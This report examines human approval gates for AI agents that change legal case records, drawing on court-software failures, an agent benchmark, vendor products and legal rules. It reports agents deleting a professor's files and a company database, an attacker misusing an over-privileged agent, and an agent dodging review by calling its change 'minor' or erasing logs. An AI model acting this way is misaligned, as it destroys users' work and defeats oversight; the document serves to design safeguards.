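# Human review of AI agents' proposed changes to legal case records

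## What happens when an AI agent can change a legal case record?

Courts, law firms and company legal departments keep their cases in databases. An organisation's *system of record* is the database it treats as authoritative, and a *case record* is everything that database holds for one case, including entries, documents, deadlines, parties and access settings. Software companies now sell ways to connect these databases to AI *agents*, which are language models that pursue a task by calling software tools as well as by producing text. With the right connection, an agent can add a document to a case, move a deadline or change who may open a file. A *review gate* prevents such a change from taking effect until an authorised person decides on it.

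Few studies directly examine review gates in legal work. The best evidence on what a wrong entry can do comes from lawsuits over court software that doesn't use AI. The evidence on what agents do comes from a simulated benchmark and vendors' descriptions of their own products.

### Three places where a case lives

The court keeps its copy in a case management system, where clerks enter hearings, orders, warrants and outcomes. A case's docket is the running list of its filings and events. Odyssey, one of the most common American systems, had reached more than 1,000 counties in 28 states, according to *Setting the Record Straight* (2019), a statement from its maker, Tyler Technologies. Federal courts use a different system.

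A law firm or legal department keeps its own record of the same dispute. Lawyers call a piece of client work a *matter*, and the matter system holds things the court never sees, such as drafts, strategy notes and the internal calendar of deadlines. The system is often several products, such as a document store (iManage or NetDocuments) and a matter tracker (LawVu or Onit).

The e-filing portal, through which lawyers submit documents to the court, sits between the two. Filed documents show that they went through it. Each page of the ACLU's *Plaintiffs Motion for SJ* (2026), a motion for summary judgment in a Tennessee federal case, is stamped with the case number, document number and filing date, and on the last page a lawyer certifies that he filed it through ECF, the federal courts' electronic filing system. In some courts, a clerk reviews a submission before it goes on the docket. In the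 federal system, it generally goes on the docket immediately, and a lawyer who wants to undo the filing has to ask the court to strike or correct it.

The same error can therefore do more harm in some records than in others. A firm can quietly fix a wrong date in its own matter file if someone notices before the deadline passes. A wrong filing reaches the judge and the other side, and a wrong docket entry can reach people who have never heard of the case but have power over the person named in it.

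### Other people act on the entries

Such an entry can spread widely, as two American counties found. Alameda County, California, switched its criminal courts to Odyssey on 1 August 2016. Clerks typed judges' orders into Odyssey, which was supposed to export them to a second database, CRIMS. The sheriff, the district attorney and the public defender used CRIMS for tasks such as working out whom to bring to court each day.

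Orders were entered late or incorrectly, or failed to transfer. Woods and Denton (2017) counted 52 cases of serious harm to clients of the county's public defender in *Petition for Original Writ of Mandate*, the office's application to the state court of appeal. In 21 of them, police made unlawful arrests on warrants a judge had already recalled or for breaches of probation conditions a judge had already struck out. A software error turned drug-offender registrations into sex-offender registrations. One man had posted bail, but CRIMS still showed none, so a police officer who looked him up would probably have taken him back into custody. These numbers are more reliable than most figures in a lawsuit because both sides stipulated that the declarations behind them were true.

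The court's own director of criminal operations declared that her staff could not keep a complete and accurate record without a redesigned interface or more people. Tyler disputed that its software was to blame, according to KQED's *Alameda County Court Dispute With Software Vendor Escalates, Could Spark Litigation*. The public defender still lost. The county court acknowledged that Odyssey had led to unlawful arrests and searches but reasoned that clerical errors happen under any system, in a passage quoted in Techdirt's *Public Defenders Continue To Fight Back Against California's Broken Case Management Software* (2017). The appeals court rejected the petition in June 2017, according to Chiv's *California appeals court rejects public defender's request to fix "flawed" court software* (2017).

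Shelby County, Tennessee, which includes Memphis, changed the computer system affecting its jail in November 2016. People then sued the county, Tyler and several other contractors, alleging that the jail had held them after its legal authority to do so had ended. The Daily Beast's *Computer Trapped People in Jail for Weeks, Lawsuit Claims* described one plaintiff whose two-day detention allegedly lasted another two weeks. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Tennessee approved a $4.9 million settlement in December 2021. According to its *Order Granting Motion for Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*, the class might include about 3,500 people. The defendants denied wrongdoing and no court ruled on the allegations, so the Shelby figures are weaker evidence than the Alameda ones.

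The cases from both counties show how a mistake spreads once it is in the record, which would happen the same way whether a person or an AI agent made the entry. No AI agent was involved in either county, so the cases cannot be used to estimate how often an agent would make a mistake.

An error in a shop's stock database mostly misleads the shop, but a court entry is closer to an instruction, and the people who carry it out work elsewhere, from a copy. Correcting the original does not correct the copy, as the case of the man with the missing bail shows, and neither correction undoes an arrest. An "undo" button in the case management system is therefore a weaker safeguard than it looks.

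Alameda also complicates the case for review gates, because much of the harm there came from missing or late entries. The court had more than 12,000 files still to upload, and the backlog grew by 200 to 300 a day. More than 100 sentenced prisoners stayed in the county jail when they should have gone to state prison, because nobody had processed their paperwork. Review gates slow entry by design, and if proposed changes pile up, a recalled warrant can stay active in the police database, as happened in 2016, while an accurate correction waits for review.

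### From instruction to commit

A language model on its own only produces text. *LLM Agents in Law* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes agents from bare models by added abilities such as planning, memory and tool use. Of these, tool use is the ability that lets an agent change a case record.

The software around the model gives it a list of tools, each with a name and the arguments it takes. To use one, the model writes a *tool call*, a structured request with the tool's name and a value for each argument. A *connector*, the software that exposes a system's functions to the agent, passes the request to that system and returns the answer for the model to read before its next step. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for these exchanges. A *read action* is a call that retrieves information and is meant to change nothing.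 A *write action* is a call that creates, alters, deletes, files or sends something.

*OmniaBench* (Shen, Fu, Xin and colleagues, 2026) tests general-purpose agents in simulated workplaces, including a law firm's litigation system. One task concerns a fictional personal-injury case that the firm is defending for a food company. The court has stayed (paused) the case. A simulated user asks the agent to confirm who the parties are, check that an archived investigation memo is still the current version, and review the file for gaps. If the case is stayed but not closed, the agent should then add screenshots from a shop's surveillance camera as a new piece of evidence and link it to the memo.

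In the run that Shen and colleagues print, the agent starts with read actions. It looks up the matter by number, fetches the client and the responsible lawyer, and lists the memo's versions. An integrity check finds a fault in the existing file, a link that connects an evidence item to itself. The agent rightly reports the fault without fixing it, since nobody had asked for a repair.

The agent then tries to change the record by calling `add_evidence`. The system rejects the call because the identifier the agent chose already belongs to another item. The agent tries the next number, the call succeeds, and a new event appears on the matter's timeline. The run took 21 steps and scored 20 out of 20.

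When the agent has written out an `add_evidence` call with every field filled in, the call is a *proposal*, a change the agent has specified but that has not yet taken effect. The *commit* is the step at which a proposal changes the case record or leaves the organisation. In the printed run, the simulated system executes the call when it arrives, with no step between proposal and commit.

A review gate belongs between the agent's finished call and its execution. Software holds the call, shows it to someone with authority over the matter, and releases it only if that person approves. Approving the user's instruction instead would not have caught the error, because the user described the evidence and the agent then picked a bad identifier. A review at the end of the run would come after the record had already changed.

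The first attempt was rejected by a validity check, which most databases run automatically, rather than by a gate. Such a check can catch a duplicate identifier. But the new item also went into the file with its relevance marked high, its custody marked secured and a collection date of 15 May 2024, and a check for duplicates would not have caught an error in any of these. A person has to know or find out whether custody really was secure.

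### How often agents succeed

One perfect run is weak evidence that the next will succeed. Shen and colleagues tested 22 models between 29 June and 15 July 2026 on a harder subset of 644 tasks, drawn from fields including shopping, banking and healthcare. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5, completed 58.5% of them on a single attempt, and GPT-5.6 Sol came second with 57.1%. On the multi-turn tasks, which include the litigation example, Claude Sonnet 5 completed 57.3%. Shen and colleagues give no separate rate for legal tasks, and such results go out of date within months.

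A failed run does not necessarily corrupt a case file, so the 42% failure rate is not the chance of corruption. Scoring on most tasks is all or nothing, so an agent fails if it makes every change correctly but leaves one required item out of its summary. In some failed runs, the agent gave up, which may leave the record unchanged. The user was also simulated, and another language model did most of the marking. When Shen and colleagues had five different models mark the same runs, all five agreed on 86% of the individual criteria.

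The breakdown of errors is more useful for designing a gate. For one model, Claude Opus 4.7, planning mistakes made up 36.7% of the errors and broken constraints another 16.5%. Badly formatted calls and similar tool-use errors made up a much smaller share. If that holds in legal systems, most faulty proposals that reach a reviewer will look fine, with the right fields in the right format, but the change should not be made at all, should be made later, or belongs in a different matter.

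Reliability over repeated runs was lower than the headline rate. In a separate experiment with two models, the share of tasks solved on every attempt dropped quickly as the number of attempts increased. A firm that sees an agent handle one intake correctly therefore has less reason to expect the same result next time than it would with a paralegal.

### What vendors have connected so far

Agents with access to legal systems are already on sale. On 12 May 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released more than 20 MCP connectors for legal software and 12 plugins that package instructions and connectors for particular kinds of practice. Bob Ambrogi of the trade site LawNext wrote that the connectors touched nearly every segment of the legal technology market.

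The connectors in Anthropic's *Claude for the legal industry* link Claude to legal records and software, and much of that access is for reading. The connector for CourtListener, a free archive of American court records, gives Claude access to federal dockets and opinions, and the one for iManage gives it access to matter history and documents. Other connectors also let Claude make changes. The Box connector can create or update content, and the one for Datasite, which hosts the confidential document rooms used in company mergers, can invite users. Through Relativity, a platform for reviewing evidence, Claude can set up matters and govern access to them. None of the connectors in the announcement files documents with a court or writes to a court's docket, so for now the risk is mainly in the firm's systems rather than the court's.

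It is hard to say how many legal teams let an agent write to their records. Anthropic's deployment guide *Claude for the legal industry* (2026) cites a survey in which 87% of general counsel said their teams used generative AI, up from 44% a year earlier. The most common use was summarising, which doesn't require write access.

Anthropic lists "explicit gates before anything is filed, sent, or relied on" among the safeguards in a public copy of the README for claude-for-legal, the repository that holds the plugins. Anthropic also writes there that a lawyer takes professional responsibility for anything that goes out. Its listing for the litigation plugin, *litigation-legal*, requires explicit confirmation before filing, sending or executing.

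These are a vendor's statements about design, and they come without measurements of how often the gates stop a bad change. According to the same README, each skill in a plugin is a plain text file, and users can edit its steps and gates. Such a gate is at least partly an instruction to the model, so it works only as long as the model follows it. A lock in the connector or the database would hold even if the model ignored its instructions.

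Timing is a second weakness. Anthropic writes in the deployment guide that lawyers review and approve outputs before anything moves downstream. It also describes Claude Cowork, its desktop application for longer jobs, as able to work for minutes or hours across local files and connected services, with the lawyer reviewing the output once it is done. That is sensible for a memo, which has no effect until someone uses it. But if the agent has write access to the document store, some of its changes may have taken effect an hour before the lawyer reviews them.

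Cedent, a smaller vendor, describes something closer to a gate in the strict sense. According to its documentation page *How drafting works*, each draft the software produces for a case stays in a queue until a person approves, edits or rejects it, however long that takes, and nothing is sent automatically. Cedent also gives drafts a trust score, but warns users not to approve a draft just because its score is high.

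Both vendors pay more attention to what leaves the office than to changes that stay inside it. Anthropic's litigation plugin keeps its own log of every matter, including deadlines and legal holds (orders to preserve evidence). Anthropic describes the plugin as a thinking partner that works alongside a matter management system rather than replacing it, but tells users to treat the log as the source of truth for the state of their portfolio. A legal department that follows this advice then has a second system of record, and Anthropic does not list additions to it among the actions that need confirmation.

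## Who is responsible for an approved action?

The person who approves an agent's proposal usually becomes responsible for it, but the reason depends on where the change goes. If it goes to a court, procedural rules apply, and a judge can punish a lawyer who breaks them. If it stays in a law firm's own matter file, those rules don't apply, and the lawyer is bound by the conduct rules of the state that licensed them. Bar associations, judges and security agencies have also published advice about AI, but most of it isn't binding.

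The AI errors that courts have dealt with have mostly been invented case citations in papers that people filed themselves. The courts' decisions therefore apply only by analogy to agents that change case records.

### Filing a paper counts as signing it

Under Rule 5(d)(3)(C) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which bind everyone who litigates a civil case in a US federal court, a filing is a person's signature if it is made through that person's e-filing account, the person authorised it, and the person's name is on the signature block. CustomsMobile reproduces the rule as it stood in May 2026. The Supreme Court adopted an amendment on electronic signatures in April 2018, according to the U.S. Courts' *Hon. Julie A. Robinson (12-CV-E)*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The 2018-2019 Amendments to the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* (2018) describes the result as a national standard.

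The authorisation requirement matters most for agents. If an agent submits a motion through a lawyer's account without the lawyer's approval, the motion arguably has no signature. According to the text in Crushendo's *Rule 11*, a court must strike an unsigned paper unless someone promptly corrects the omission. But the lawyer would have to explain what happened, because the court sees only the login. The Northern District of California, a federal trial court, presumes that e-filers signed whatever they submitted.

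Under Rule 11(b), a lawyer who presents a paper to the court certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that it has no improper purpose, that its legal arguments are warranted and that its factual claims have evidentiary support. The lawyer makes this certification by signing or filing the paper, and also by "later advocating" it. A lawyer who discovers an agent's unauthorised motion and then argues from it at a hearing has therefore adopted it.

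An opponent who wants sanctions must serve the motion on the lawyer 21 days before filing it with the court, as Florida Justice's *FRCP 11 Sanctions* explains, and the lawyer can use that time to withdraw the bad paper. The court can still pursue sanctions on its own initiative. The lawyer also can't count on the clerk as a second reviewer, since Rule 5 forbids clerks to refuse a paper solely because its form is wrong.

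The review gate should require a lawyer to approve the finished paper, including its exhibits. An earlier instruction such as "file the motion when it's ready" leaves it unclear whether the lawyer authorised the version the agent produced. In one simple design, the agent leaves the signature block blank and the software adds the lawyer's name only on approval. The rules don't require that order, but it would make an accidental signature harder. Silence should also never count as approval. If a proposal goes through automatically after an hour without an answer, nobody has made the inquiry that Rule 11 requires.

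### Can an agent use a lawyer's filing login?

Under *Local Rule 5-1* of the federal court for the Northern District of California, a lawyer's login is equivalent to a permanent individual signature. The lawyer may authorise "another person", such as a paralegal, to file with it but keeps full responsibility for the document. The rule does not address software, and the word "person" fits it poorly.

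The U.S. Court of Federal Claims' *RCFC Appendix E* allows only the owner's "authorized agent" to use a login. An AI agent probably doesn't qualify, because in law an agent is a person or organisation with authority to act for someone else, and courts generally treat software as a tool that its user operates. The Eastern District of Texas issues logins to admitted attorneys, who agree to protect their passwords and immediately report any that are compromised. Giving the password to an AI agent that also reads email from strangers fits poorly with that promise.

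None of these rules expressly bans an AI agent from logging in, and none clearly permits it. But in its *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the State Bar of California says lawyers must not let AI systems file documents autonomously or communicate with a court on their behalf. The word "autonomously" seems to allow an agent to fill in the portal's forms and then stop so that a lawyer can check the document and submit it. The court that issued the login would still have to decide whether the agent may work inside the lawyer's logged-in session.

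Security is another argument against letting an agent share a lawyer's login. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends that every agent have its own identity and cryptographic keys. In one of its scenarios, an attacker takes over a minor tool used by a purchasing agent that has too much access. The attacker changes contracts and approves payments, and the logs look legitimate because the actions are recorded under a trusted identity. If an agent using a lawyer's login were compromised this way, the court's log would attribute the attacker's changes to the lawyer.

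The safest arrangement is to keep filing passwords where the agent can't reach them. The agent gets its own account in the firm's systems with permission to prepare filings, and a person submits them.

### Supervision rules written for people

Approved actions other than filings fall mainly under professional conduct rules. The American Bar Association's (ABA) Model Rules bind lawyers only once a state adopts them, often with changes. Rule 1.1 requires competence. Rule 5.1 makes managing lawyers responsible for having measures in place so that the firm's other lawyers follow the rules, and Rule 5.3 does the same for help from nonlawyers.

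ABA Formal Opinion 512, which gives advice on how to read these rules, applied them to generative AI in July 2024. It was the ABA's first formal ethics guidance on the subject, according to WashU Law's *Legal Ethics*. Its list of duties, as quoted by the law firm Akerman, includes supervising "employees and agents", but the opinion predates the spread of AI agents, so the phrase almost certainly refers to people.

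At least three state bars addressed AI agents in 2026. The Oregon State Bar's *Chatbots and AI Agent Communications*, approved in February, states that lawyers may use agents to deal with potential clients and that it "would be prudent" to make an agent's autonomous actions subject to lawyer approval. In the opinion's example, a lawyer gives an agent the goal of signing up a client, and the agent decides by itself to send an engagement letter. In Oregon, whether someone is a client depends on what that person reasonably believes. The letter could therefore create duties to a person the lawyer never meant to represent, and deleting it from the matter file would not remove those duties.

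NWSidebar's *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake* (2026) points out that the opinion applies Rule 5.3 to the company providing the service. The lawyer supervises the vendor, for example by checking references, security policies and confidentiality terms. Oregon does not treat the agent itself as a nonlawyer employee. California's State Bar extends supervision to the software, taking the view in a footnote to its guidance that the duty of competence itself requires a lawyer to supervise "technological agents".

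The two approaches overlap, since Oregon also expects lawyers to understand and monitor their tools. But California's is harder to satisfy with paperwork. A lawyer there must know when the agent can act without a prompt and which data it can reach, and must reassess the agent after updates. So someone has to retest a review gate when the vendor changes the model, even if the gate's own code stays the same.

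California is also stricter about approval. Its State Bar says that no document may go to a court without a lawyer's review and approval, and that an agent must not send client information outside the firm without safeguards and human review. It also makes lawyers responsible for reviewing and approving "all outputs, decisions, advice, and filings". Taken literally, this would require a lawyer to approve every tag an agent adds to a file. But elsewhere the guidance requires more oversight of more autonomous agents, which suggests that the State Bar intended the level of review to vary.

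The California guidance is not a rule, although it often uses the word "must". Mohebbi and Brewer (2026), in *Request for Approval and Publication of Updated 2026 Practical Guidance*, submitted it to the State Bar's board in May 2026, after the state's supreme court directed the bar to consider agentic AI. They describe separate amendments to the official comments on rules 1.1, 5.1, 5.3 and three others, which the supreme court would need to adopt. A lawyer would still be unwise to ignore the guidance, because the State Bar also brings disciplinary cases. In April 2026 it publicised three that involved misuse of AI and fabricated authorities.

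The Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use* (2026), which also covers agents, takes the position that AI creates no new duties and that existing duties apply in new settings. The Washington State Bar Association's *Advisory Opinion 202505* (2025) covers mostly the same duties.

AI agents change how lawyers perform their duties, though not the duties themselves, since an agent with write access may act before anyone reviews its work. The National Law Review's *From Human-in-the-Loop to Human-at-the-Helm* (2026) therefore concludes that lawyers must control what an agent is allowed to do as well as check what it wrote.

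Rules 5.1 and 5.3 place part of that control with the firm's managers. They should decide which actions stop at a gate, and individual users should not be able to switch the gate off. Users of Anthropic's legal plugins can edit the gates in a text file, so meeting that standard would require a lock outside the file. Reviewers also need real power to refuse an action. Under California's guidance, a junior lawyer must exercise independent judgment even when a senior lawyer directs the use of an AI tool, so a gate that lets the senior lawyer quietly reverse the junior's refusal would undermine that requirement.

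### Judges who sign what others drafted

Judges were approving other people's drafts long before AI existed. In many courts, the judge rules aloud and one side's lawyer writes up the order for the judge to sign. The lawyer's draft is similar to an agent's proposed change, and a recent California case shows how the review can fail.

*In re Domestic Partnership of Campos & Munoz* (2026), which the State Bar of California's *Is the Use of AI a Choice?* reprints in full, began as a dispute over visits to a dog. Munoz's lawyer relied on two court decisions. One didn't exist and came from a blogger's article on Reddit. The other had a false citation, and the real case of that name was about spousal support. A court commissioner, sitting as a temporary judge, ruled for Munoz and told the losing side's lawyer to draft the order. The draft cited both cases, and the commissioner approved it as conforming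 to the oral ruling.

The California Court of Appeal held in March 2026 that a court abuses its discretion if it relies in material part on fictional cases. Both the court and the parties must verify the citations in an order, even when a party drafted it. The appeals court did not formally reprimand the commissioner, and it left the order in place, because the losing side had drafted it and had not objected. It fined Munoz's lawyer $5,000 for citing the fictional cases on appeal and then insisting, after a warning, that they were real.

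The commissioner apparently checked only whether the draft matched the ruling. Nobody had asked whether the cases existed. Similarly, a reviewer of an agent's proposal might confirm that a new deadline matches the judge's order but not notice that it is in the wrong matter. A gate should therefore state what the approver is vouching for.

Munoz's lawyer later said she had assumed the citations "had already been vetted" because they were in the court's official record. Mixon, a managing attorney in another district of the same court, calls this citation laundering. *Citation Laundering* (Mixon, 2026) describes how a false authority gains credibility each time it passes through a genuine document. Once a person approves an agent's mistake, the next reader has less reason to question it than if it had stayed a draft.

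The result was different two months later in *H.C. v. Contreras*, a case about a request to protect a boy from his father. The trial judge adopted fictitious authority from the father's side even though opposing counsel had "directly and swiftly" pointed out the errors (quoted in Volokh, 2026, *California Judge "Cited and Relied on a Fictitious Case" Submitted by Lawyer*). This time the appeals court reversed (Atkins, 2026, *Calif. Panel Reverses Order For Citing Atty's Bogus Case Law*). Both judges had made an error, but only in the second case had the losing side objected in time. If someone has already challenged a fact in an agent's proposal, the challenge has to reach the person approving the proposal.

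These are published appellate decisions, so they bind California's trial courts. California Rule of Court 10.430 is also binding, and it requires any court that allows generative AI to adopt a policy under which judges and staff must take reasonable steps to verify AI-generated material they create or use. On 13 March the *Campos* judges extended a footnote in their opinion to say that judges who don't use AI themselves also need to check, because the lawyers who send them draft orders might use it.

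England and Wales rely on guidance instead. The Judiciary of England and Wales' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (8 October 2025) makes judges personally responsible for material produced in their name and requires them always to read the underlying documents. It also applies to clerks and judicial assistants, and recommends that judges discuss AI use with their staff. It defines an AI agent but has no specific rule for one that writes to a case record, though its principle still applies fairly directly. A judge who approves an order after reading only an agent's summary of the evidence has not followed the guidance, even if the summary is accurate.

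### The EU regulates the system as well as the reviewer

The EU's AI Act, which is binding legislation, classes an AI system as high-risk if it is meant to be used by a court, or on a court's behalf, to research and interpret facts and law or to apply the law to facts (Annex III, point 8). A law firm's internal agent would not normally fall under this point.

Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to build it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking), override or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A court that assigns approvals to whichever clerk is free would have trouble meeting this requirement.

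Many agents that update case records may fall outside the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. Under Recital 61, the high-risk category doesn't cover purely ancillary administrative work that doesn't affect the administration of justice in individual cases, such as anonymising judgments or communication between staff. A recital helps courts interpret the Act but isn't a rule. An agent that drafts the reasons for an order looks high-risk, unlike one that renames scanned files.

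Docket entries are harder to classify. In Alameda County, clerks who entered recalled warrants were doing administrative work, but their errors led to arrests, so it is hard to argue that the entries had no effect on individual cases. However, point 8 covers research, interpretation and applying the law, and typing in an order that a judge has already made is none of these. This second argument probably fits the wording better. If so, the Act does not require human oversight for the type of error that led to the Alameda arrests, and a court that wants human review of docket entries will have to adopt it voluntarily.

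The high-risk duties were due to apply to these systems from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, moves the date to 2 December 2027.

### Naming the responsible person in advance

Legal rules identify a lawyer or a judge as responsible after something has gone wrong. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners focus more on what an organisation can then find out. Their guidance, released on 1 May by the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026), describes a scenario where several agents share a job such as updating records. One plans, another retrieves information and a third makes the change. When the result is wrong, the logs are fragmented and nobody can tell which part caused the error.

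The agencies recommend that organisations clearly assign responsibility for errors and define legal accountability and ownership of the risk in their policies. The agencies don't specify who should be responsible. They do say that the system's designers or operators, never the agent, should decide when approval is necessary. Otherwise, an agent could avoid review by labelling its own change "minor".

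The approver shares responsibility with whoever decides which actions need review. If a firm's IT manager exempts deadline changes, for example, no reviewer sees them. The firm therefore needs a named owner for the list of actions that require review, as well as a named approver for each proposal. The agencies also want a person to review any request to delete logs or audit records, because an agent could otherwise erase the evidence of who approved what.

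The guidance says that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. This is hard to apply to legal work because most case records contain confidential information, and a law firm that followed it literally would keep agents away from nearly all of them. The guidance is general security advice and is not binding, but a firm that uses agents more widely should at least record who accepted the risk.

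### What staff can approve

Lawyers and judges have always delegated work, and sending every proposed change to a lawyer would soon create a long queue. Staff can do much of the checking, but the lawyer or judge often remains responsible for the result.

| Action | Who may do it | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Submit a paper to a federal court | The account's owner must authorise it; in the Northern District of California, another person may then submit it under *Local Rule 5-1* | Binding |
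| Verify citations in a court paper | The lawyer responsible for submitting it, personally | Binding precedent in California |
| Sign a court order | The judge, even if a party drafted it | Binding precedent in California |
| Verify AI-generated material used inside a court | The judge or staff member who creates or uses it | Binding on California courts that allow generative AI |
| Review an intake chatbot's conversations | Staff with appropriate training, according to the Oregon State Bar | Advisory |
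| Approve an agent's edit to a firm's matter file | Probably trained staff, under a lawyer's supervision | Inferred from Rule 5.3 |

The strict rule on citations comes from *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeal in which 21 of the 23 case quotations in the opening brief were fabricated. The court held that the lawyer responsible for a paper must have "personally read and verified" every citation in it. A paralegal can look the cases up first, but the lawyer still has to read them. A gate for court papers should therefore accept approval only from the responsible lawyer.

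The last row is the least certain and probably covers the most proposals. No bar opinion discussed here expressly lets a paralegal approve an agent's edits to a matter file. But paralegals already make such edits, and Rule 5.3 allows this as long as a lawyer makes reasonable efforts to supervise them. It would be odd if a paralegal could change a client's address but not approve the same change from an agent. Approving a new limitation deadline (the last date for bringing a claim) is different because working out the date can take legal judgment.

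Under the Model Rules, a supervising lawyer is also responsible for a nonlawyer's misconduct if the lawyer knew about it in time to limit the damage and did nothing. If a paralegal flags a doubtful proposal, the gate should hold it and send it to a named lawyer. If the proposal went to a shared inbox that nobody reads, the firm would have a record of the warning, but no one would have acted on it.

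## Which write actions need approval?

A firm has to sort write actions by the harm a wrong one could do. If every action goes to a reviewer, reviewers start to approve changes without checking them, according to *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, security guidance from Amazon Web Services (AWS). Without any review, an agent can move a filing deadline and nobody will notice.

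Whether a write action needs approval depends mainly on four properties: whether anyone can undo the change, whether it leaves the organisation, whether it has legal effect, and who will rely on it before anyone checks it. Studies of legal work have not tested a classification like this. Court procedures give direct evidence about undoing changes, and most of the other evidence comes from general research and guidance on AI agents.

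### Restoring a file and correcting a docket

In 2026 William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Anthropic's Claude to update the page numbers in some old lecture notes and went to lunch. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that while he was away, the agent accidentally deleted his current syllabus and a year of constitutional law notes. It also found one wrong page reference but didn't correct it. Baude recovered the files through Dropbox's version history, according to NDTV.

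Baude was luckier than a company that lost its entire database when another Claude agent deleted it in nine seconds. Dropbox had kept earlier versions of his files, he could restore them himself, and presumably nobody had acted on the missing files in the meantime.

Lawyers can't roll back a filing on a federal court's docket themselves. Under the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Electronic Case Filing Policies and Procedures Manual* (2010), lawyers can fix a mistake by restarting the filing before they commit the transaction, but after that only the clerk's office can make changes. Staff correct the error, or tell the lawyer how to, and add a Notice of Correction to the docket explaining the error and the fix. Every registered e-filer in the case gets an electronic notice of the correction, and staff send paper copies to everyone else.

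Correcting a docket adds an entry that draws attention to the mistake, whereas restoring a file can remove every trace of it. Courts differ in how much of the original they leave. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland, the old entry stays with "FILED IN ERROR" at the front, and only court users can open the document (*Documents Filed in Error*). In the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit, the clerk's office deletes the document but changes the docket text to record what happened (*I made a mistake, such as filing in the wrong case*).

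Other people may read a court filing before an error in it can be corrected. *File a Case*, from PACER, the federal courts' public access service, says lawyers, parties and the public get immediate access to case information. *What happens if a document is filed in error?*, from the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Northern District of Oklahoma, warns filers that real-time notices will reveal most errors immediately and that the court very rarely deletes an entry. A Virginia court's checklist of common mistakes includes filing in the wrong case, attaching the wrong document and failing to redact personal identifiers. If an agent files a client's full bank account number, the clerk can block the link but can't retrieve copies people have already downloaded.

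One advantage of the automatic notices, though, is that a corrective entry sends the right information to the people who received the wrong information, as the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Western District of Wisconsin explains in *Filers Who Make an Error Should Make a Corrective Entry*. Alameda County had no dependable way to do this, so its police could go on using an old copy. But a second notice helps only if the recipient reads it before acting on the first.

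A filing can also start or miss a deadline. Under Rule 5 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, filing a paper through the court's system also serves it on (formally delivers it to) registered users. Service is complete on filing unless the filer learns that the paper didn't reach the person. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas, deadlines triggered by a faulty document still run from the original filing unless the court orders otherwise (*Correcting Errors in Documents*). The Tenth Circuit doesn't automatically extend a deadline because of a user's error. If an agent files the wrong brief an hour before the deadline and the lawyer files the right one the next morning, the correction may be too late.

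An agent can also fail to serve a paper that it has filed correctly. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri does not serve sealed papers through its e-filing system, so a lawyer must deliver them another way. An agent that treated a sealed paper as served once it was filed would leave the other side without the document.

Federal Rule 60(a), as reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Rule 60*, also lets a court correct a clerical mistake in a judgment, order or other part of the record whenever one is found, with or without notice. While an appeal is pending, the court needs the appeals court's permission.

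In a case summarised by the law firm Severson & Werson, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, explained that Rule 60(a) lets a court correct a judgment to match what it actually decided, but not change the decision. If an agent types $5,000 into an order when the judge said $500, the court can correct the figure under Rule 60(a). But if the judge chose $5,000 because the agent's summary of the evidence was wrong, the order accurately records the decision, and the losing side needs another route, such as a Rule 60(b) motion or an appeal.

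Even a clerical error can last for years. An opinion of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit describes a January 2000 judgment that dismissed a man's case "without prejudice", which normally leaves a person free to sue again. The trial court had meant "with prejudice" but didn't correct the judgment until May 2009. By then the defendant, PNS, was trying to get a state court to set aside a default judgment, which a court can enter when a party doesn't respond.

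### Sorting the actions

The table below uses five treatments. *Automatic* changes take effect without review, but the software logs them. For *draft-only* actions, the agent prepares the document and a person submits it from their own account. *One approver* means one person must approve the proposal, and *two approvers* means two people must approve it separately. If an action is *unavailable*, the agent has no tool for it.

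A *disposition* is the recorded outcome of a case or charge, a *sealing status* controls whether the public can see a file, and a *trust account* holds clients' money. The assignments are judgments based on the four properties, and an organisation with different risks could reasonably change some of them.

| Action | Can anyone undo it? | Does it leave the organisation? | Does it have legal effect? | Who relies on it first? | Treatment |
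|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal note | Yes | No | Rarely | Colleagues | Automatic |
| Task | Yes | No | No | The person assigned | Automatic |
| Document upload | Usually | Only if others share the folder | Sometimes, for evidence | The legal team | One approver |
| Deadline | Until the date passes | No | Not itself, but missing the real date can | Everyone using the calendar | One approver; two for a limitation date |
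| Party name | Yes | Through letters and forms | Sometimes | Staff checking for conflicts of interest | One approver |
| Sealing status | Not once someone reads the file | Yes, if it opens the file | Yes | The public | One approver to seal; two to unseal |
| Disposition | The entry, but not what follows | Yes | Yes | Police and jails | One approver, the same day |
| Trust-account payment | Often not | Yes | Yes | The bank and the payee | Unavailable |
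| Service on a party | No | Yes | Yes | The other side | Draft-only |
| Court filing | Only by adding to the record | Yes | Yes | The judge, the parties and the public | Draft-only |
| Deletion | Only if a copy survives | No | Yes, if there is a duty to keep the item | Anyone who searches later | Unavailable |

AWS is stricter about the first two rows. Its baseline lets agents read freely but requires one reviewer even for low-risk writes. Notes and tasks are easy to fix, though, and reviewing them all would take attention away from deadlines. The software should still label each note as the agent's work and link it to its source. Otherwise, a colleague or another agent may treat a guess in the note as fact.

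Dispositions have one approver even though an error can lead to an arrest. A second approval might catch a few more errors, but it would delay correct entries, and much of the harm in Alameda came from late entries. The approver can usually compare the proposal with the judge's signed order, which makes a single check more reliable. A delay does much less harm when the proposal is to unseal a file, because the file stays sealed for another day.

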